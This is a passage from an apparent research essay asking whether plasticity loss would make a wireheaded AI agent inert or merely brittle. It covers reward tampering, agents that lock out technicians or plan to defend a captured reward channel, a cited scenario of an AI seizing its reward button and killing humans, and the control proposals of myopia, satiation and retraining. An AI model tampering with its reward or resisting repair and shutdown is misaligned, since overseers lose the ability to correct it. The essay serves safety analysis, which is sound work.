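Exploration problems probably carry over to language models, but their effects depend on the training algorithm. Suppose an outside reward replaces the self-grade and every answer the model now gives earns 0. With a moving-average baseline of 0.95, the advantage starts at −0.95 and stays negative for dozens of rounds, which makes the model's habitual answers less likely and other answers more likely. With GRPO, every advantage is zero because all answers in the group earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing until it happens to produce a better answer.

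### Adapting without new weights

A small game-playing agent usually receives only the current screen or the last few as input. If the reward rule changes but the screens look the same, its behaviour can change only through its weights, apart from random exploration. A language model receives a long text, which can include a notice that the grading has changed, a record of failed attempts or a plan written several steps earlier. The model can act differently because of this text without any change to its weights. Schulz therefore erased the prompt before the learning test, so that no copy had its own history as input.

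Deployed models often run with fixed weights, so a reward captured during use has no effect on them unless someone later trains on the data. In the forum post, Africa and Ting do not consider self-grading a major problem at present, because developers usually filter such data before training on it. They expect it to matter more if models begin to learn continuously without supervision.

*Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) gives evidence that models can improve through text and code alone. A model proposes revisions to a harness, which is the program around a model, including its instructions and tools. A selection step then chooses among the proposals in each round. Models trained only on single revisions could improve harnesses over several rounds, and training on sequences of revisions did not consistently improve results further. The gains at test time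 come from the changed harness, although the ability to propose good changes came partly from earlier training.

How far context can replace weight updates depends on the model and the task. Before training in Xi and colleagues' environments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.0 in a grid world with written instructions and 28.6 on the shopping site. Training in one environment raised the agent's score there by 15 to 65 points. Without further weight updates, its average score in the other four changed by −3 to +7 points. These are small models from 2024, and larger ones may adapt better, but here weight updates raised scores much more than context did.

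The ability to use context is a skill stored in the weights, so a long plateau could erode it along with other skills. Africa and Ting's experiment doesn't show whether that happened to their models. A quick test would be to tell the self-graded Llama in its prompt that an outside judge now scores its summaries, and see whether the summaries improve before any further training.

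## Does losing plasticity make a wireheaded agent safe or only brittle?

An agent that could no longer adapt to a changed reward might be harmless, since it could do little to change the reward back. Some writers on AI risk expect wireheaded agents to be harmless for the simpler reason that an agent with all the reward it can get has nothing left to do. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked in a tweet, quoted in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, that no superintelligent AI will take on a task harder than hacking its own reward function.

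The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* asks why an agent clever enough to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't just increase its own reward counter. On this view, advanced AI would usually fail by "bricking" itself, ignoring commands and losing interest in everything else. Safeguards around the counter would only delay this until the agent was clever enough to break them. An earlier discussion, mentioned in the comments, treats hackable rewards as a safety valve. If so, securing the reward channel removes that protection, and work meant to make AI safer could make it more dangerous.

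Most alignment researchers reject the idea that a capable agent would wirehead, according to *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post whose author endorses neither side. A common objection is that such an agent would understand its real task and see that hacking a counter doesn't accomplish it. A defender of the theorem can answer that an agent that understands its task this well should also understand what its designers would call harm, which would make alignment easy. One commenter considered what would happen after an agent wireheaded, and expected people to turn it off within a few days.

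An agent that controls its own reward has a reason to resist interference. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may conclude that it is rewarded for the reward signal being sent, and that no observation can refute this. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, gives the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number, which the agent sees through a camera. The agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, and it will learn that its reward depends on what the camera sees, not on what the box displays. It can then always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, until none is left for humans.

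*Reward button alignment*, a forum post about AI that plans with a learned model of the world, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that an AI that wants people to press its reward button would seize the button when it could, and would probably try to kill most or all humans to stop them interfering.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an article on the work of Cohen and colleagues, compares the agent to a heroin addict but says there is no reason why the agent should be "cognitively impaired". Plasticity loss might be such a reason.

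### The argument from plasticity

Both sides of the forum debate ask what a wireheaded agent would be motivated to do. An argument from plasticity is about what it would be able to do:

1. A long constant reward destroys the agent's ability to learn.
2. Defending a threatened reward channel requires new learning.
3. Nothing restores the ability to learn before the threat succeeds.
4. So the agent will not resist.

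The three premises support the conclusion only if they hold almost exactly. An agent that learns at a tenth of its former speed will still resist a threat that lasts long enough, and a single defence that needs no learning defeats the argument.

### Does a constant reward destroy the ability to learn?

The evidence is too weak to say that constant reward targets destroy plasticity. Large constant offsets harmed small networks, but the targets in those experiments still varied, and several design choices reduce the harm. The direct experiment, training on a long plateau of constant reward, is still missing.

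Researchers disagree about whether changing targets cause plasticity loss. Klein and colleagues contrast the dormant-neuron experiments, which point to moving targets as the cause, with work by Elsayed and Mahmood, who link changing targets more to forgetting than to lost plasticity. Elsayed and Mahmood argue that when only the targets change, the network in theory has to update only its output layer. Repairing a reward channel is a change of this kind, because the agent's observations stay the same and only the rewards differ. Relearning could then be fairly quick, unless the reward plateau has made the features nearly identical, so the premise that the agent has lost plasticity depends heavily on how far its features have collapsed.

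Selection also favors agents that resist plasticity loss. An agent that manages to capture its reward channel has probably had long, successful training on changing targets, and a design that loses plasticity easily would tend to stall before it became capable of the capture. The best counterargument is that constant targets affect networks differently. A network can cope with years of varied targets, and its features can still flatten when the variation stops, particularly with weight decay.

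A defender of the argument could also try to make the premise true by design. Plasticity loss is much more likely in a small network trained with plain squared error, a discount factor close to 1 and no normalization. I think this is the best case for the premise, but the same choices make the agent worse at its job long before it captures its reward.

### Does defence require new learning?

A network can lose capacity to learn new tasks and still perform its old ones. When researchers deleted the dormant neurons in Atari agents, the agents scored as well as before. An agent that learned to lock a door before its reward became constant doesn't need to learn anything to lock it again.

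Metoyer's grid-world agents acted almost at random overall, but their tampering still followed their needs. They pressed the reset button on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when their needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when their needs grew quickly, compared with 14 per cent for random play. In replays, the trained agents earned 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from their needs. So an agent can be very bad at everything else and still be good at keeping itself satisfied. No one tried to take the button away, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have defended it.

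Plasticity loss would help preserve a wireheaded agent's old defences, such as locking the door, because these can fade only while the weights can still change. Under a constant reward, the estimated values of locking the door and leaving it open both become 100, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate loses its reason to lock it. A separate policy network may keep the habit longer because it gets almost no training signal while the reward is constant.

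Planning is a more serious problem for the premise. The author of *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes agents that learn a model of the world, a model of the reward at each step and a value function, and then choose actions by comparing imagined futures. Suppose a technician will reach the reward computer in 50 steps and the reward will be 0 from then on. With γ at 0.99, leaving the door open is worth

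1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴⁹ = 39.5

while locking it is worth 100. The planner locks the door the first time it ever meets a technician, with no change to its weights. The author of *Reward button alignment* makes the same point about practice: people reached the moon without millions of attempts, because they expected good things to follow and worked out the steps.

In some designs, the planner's reward model also trains on the plateau and may learn to predict a reward of 1 whatever happens. The two plans are then both worth 100, and the planner has no reason to move. But a world model also predicts what the agent will see next, and those targets keep varying while the reward is constant. Most of the planner's networks would therefore still train on varying targets, and the agent may still predict that cutting a certain cable stops the reward.

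A wireheaded agent may be able to defend its reward even after its network loses plasticity. A language model may respond to a warning in its context without a weight update. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* suggests that a wireheaded AI could also build a second AI, which would still be able to learn, to look after its reward and then sit at the maximum "until the sun burns out".

The premise fits well for an agent that learns only from the rewards it has received and has never lost its reward channel. On the plateau, all its actions are worth 100, including the ones that would stop the technician. It gets no signal that anything is wrong until the reward drops, and by then the repair is finished. But a fully plastic agent of this kind would also fail to resist the first repair, because it has no experience of the threat. Plasticity starts to matter only if the agent recaptures the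 channel and people come to repair it again.

A short horizon also provides some of the safety that the argument attributes to plasticity loss. At 15 decisions a second, the rate of a standard Atari agent, a threat 1,000 steps away is 67 seconds off. Losing the reward at that point lowers the agent's discounted return by 0.004 out of 100 with γ at 0.99, and by 368 out of 1,000 with γ at 0.999. Cohen and colleagues list myopia, the deliberate use of short horizons, among the proposed ways to stop agents from interfering with their rewards, though they have concerns about all of those proposals.

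### Can the ability to learn come back in time?

Klein and colleagues list about 50 methods for preventing or reversing plasticity loss, and developers adopt some of them for reasons unrelated to wireheading. SR-SPR, an Atari agent, applies soft resets to its early layers and full resets to its later ones, which lets it make up to 16 updates per step without its performance collapsing. BBF uses the same scheme with a deeper network, and Klein and colleagues rank it as the best agent without a world model on the Atari 100k benchmark. Layer normalization, which many networks routinely include, can revive dead units.

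Two of the methods could respond to the plateau itself. DrM makes its resets stronger as the share of dormant neurons rises. Automatic Soft Parameter Reset estimates whether the best weights for the task have shifted and, if so, moves the network towards its starting distribution. The drop should trigger this reset, just when the agent needs to learn.

Simple reset schedules also leave little time for damage to build up. At 15 steps a second, an agent that resets all its weights every 200,000 steps does so every 3.7 hours.

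The best reply is that fresh weights are not enough. With only maximum rewards in the buffer, the reset that lets the agent learn again also erases its habit of locking the door. An agent that resets all its weights therefore can't have both the habit and the ability to learn, though an agent that resets them partially might.

The agent also needs relevant experience to learn from. If a repair takes an hour, a restored network gets at most 54,000 steps of new experience. For an agent that learns only from rewards, none of those steps contains a lost reward until the repair succeeds. The premise may therefore be true in practice for a small agent without a planner, but it is much weaker for agents that can anticipate the loss.

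### Inert, safe and brittle

Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that the agent won't resist, not that it is safe. Three definitions distinguish these properties.

An agent is *inert* toward a particular repair if running the agent makes the repair at most slightly less likely to succeed. Formally, q ≥ q₀ − δ, where q is the probability of success with the agent running, q₀ is the probability if people had paused it at the moment it captured its reward, and δ is a tolerance such as 0.01. Because the baseline is a pause at the capture, obstacles the agent created afterward, such as a door it locked last week, count as resistance.

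An agent is *safe* at a limit h if the probability that it causes serious harm is below h over the period from the capture until people correct it or switch it off. Resisting correction or shutdown may not be harmful in itself, but it makes that period longer.

An agent is *brittle* toward a change in reward if it earned close to the maximum before the change but, after a fixed amount of training on the new reward, does worse than a fresh network given the same training.

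| Agent | Inert? | Safe? | Brittle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to lock the door before the capture | Not toward a visitor at the door | Only if delay is harmless | Yes, if plasticity is lost |
| Never met a threat | Yes, unless it plans ahead | Depends on its routine actions | Yes, if plasticity is lost |
| Behaves erratically after the drop | Mostly, but may obstruct by accident | Not if it controls anything dangerous | Yes, if it stays erratic |

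Suppose the first agent is a robot that shares a building with its reward computer. After people twice walked in and corrected its reward, it learned to lock the door, and then it found a way to hold its reward constant. If the habit of locking the door survives the plateau, lost plasticity leaves it in place, so the robot may go on locking the door when someone is inside or when the building is on fire. A technician who repairs the computer over the network meets no resistance, because the robot never learned to deal with that. Whether people can switch the robot off therefore depends on which repair they think of.

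The second robot has never had a visitor, so if it learns only from rewards, it lets the technician in whether or not it is still plastic. After the visit, a plastic robot may go back to useful work, or it may recapture the channel and learn to keep people out. A robot that has lost its plasticity does neither. The argument is most persuasive here, because the robot can no longer learn from one failure how to defend the channel better. But the developers can get much the same benefit by closing the route that the robot used.

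The third robot is harmless until the repair. Then the reward drops, Adam's first steps are several times their normal size, and the robot's value estimates change unpredictably. *Superintelligence and wireheading* divides an AI into modules that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict results, assign values and choose. If most of these modules started to produce random output, the AI would become useless and probably do little damage. But if only the value module did, the others would go on working competently towards arbitrary ends.

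That is uncomfortably close to a planner after the drop, whose value network has seen only a constant while its world model has trained on varied data. But value estimates that change at every update wouldn't support a plan that takes weeks, so the danger looks more like a malfunction than scheming. A malfunctioning agent can still do harm if it drives a forklift. Agents that behave randomly also keep acting. Metoyer's agents picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes and opened the door in 14 to 17 per cent.

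### An agent that can't relearn is hard to correct

Developers retrain an agent through the same process that the agent would use to learn a defence. If a plateau has damaged that process, the new reward has little effect on the agent, including on its bad habits. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares control over an AI's motivations to steering a car. The wheels have to respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel, and supervisors should likewise be able to change an AI's goals at once, even while it is pursuing plans they don't understand. Plasticity loss makes those goals harder to change.

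Plasticity loss hinders developers' retraining less than it first appears to, because they have more resources than the agent. During an hour's repair, the agent has 54,000 steps and whatever data it happens to collect. The developers can train it for 50 million steps, choose the data, clear the optimiser and reset any layers they like. In principle, there is a middle range in which the agent learns too slowly to defend itself but quickly enough for developers to retrain it over a longer period.

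Developers would find it difficult to hit that range on purpose. Damage may depend on how long the plateau lasts, which they don't control. If they had noticed the capture, they would have ended it.

Developers who kept a copy of the weights from before the agent captured its reward can restore it and lose little, because the agent learned nothing useful on the plateau. The restored agent also needs correcting, since it went on to capture its reward the first time, but it can still learn. Plasticity loss is mainly a problem for agents that learn continuously in use and have no clean copy, or that can reach their own backups.

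### Could a designer rely on it?

A designer would first have to show that plasticity loss happens reliably in the actual system, which is difficult to check before it matters. Maheshwari and colleagues note that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown, which makes it hard to detect directly, so they measure performance instead. That doesn't work for a wireheaded agent, which gets the maximum reward whatever state its network is in. Probe tasks on a copy of the network would be more informative, but they don't show whether the agent could learn the particular thing a defence requires.

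Average results would not be enough either, because a safeguard also has to work in exceptional cases, and two of Metoyer's 80 DoorKey agents solved the task despite having the tampering action. For a result of 0 in 20, Metoyer gives a 95 per cent interval that reaches 17 per cent. To be similarly confident that an agent resists fewer than one repair in a thousand, a designer would need about 3,000 independent trials without any resistance. Expert judgement is a poor substitute for such trials, as the experiments failed to support nine of the 23 hypotheses about these agents that Metoyer wrote down in advance.

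The designer would also have to rule out defences from outside the damaged network, including planners, notes in a model's context and other programs the agent can start. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from If Anyone Builds It, raises a related difficulty, which is that training would have to produce an AI that stays lazy as it grows and modifies itself, and that never wants to build one that isn't lazy. An inert agent has the same problem if it can train a fresh network or call on another model. The designer would also need evidence that the agent stays calm when the reward drops and that retraining still works afterwards. An agent that met all these conditions would have to be simple and closely confined, and most of its safety would then come from the confinement.

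Other approaches change what the agent gains from resisting without changing its ability to learn. In Metoyer's DoorKey experiments, a penalty of 0.1 per press from the start of training raised the number of solved runs from 1 in 20 to 20 in 20. A penalty of 0.01 raised it only to 3 in 20. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep tampering at the higher penalty, which was one of the nine predictions that failed. The higher penalty prevents wireheading but would not help with an agent that has already escaped the penalty.

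Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* is closer to the safety valve. If an AI turns out to want high reward for its own sake, developers could give it a reward of 1 after every task, provided they don't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. In the post's example, the developers compute a training update from that reward but don't apply it to the deployed model. The AI gets the reward it wants, but the deployed network never trains on the near-constant target.

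Developers use the AI's own choices to find a guaranteed payment that it values as much as, say, a 99 per cent chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. If the AI also thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the developers will keep their promise, it has no reason to try to seize control unless it thinks its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent. A second proposal, from Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, is to shape the AI's training so that any reward hacking it learns generalises to a harmless form of reward-seeking, which developers could then satisfy in this way.

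Neither proposal depends on the AI becoming less capable, so retraining remains possible. But satiation covers only preferences that take few resources to satisfy. If the AI also has ambitious goals, satisfying those preferences could give the ambitious goals more influence over what it does. Redwood Research does not expect satiation to keep working indefinitely, and still sees a high risk that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would take control.
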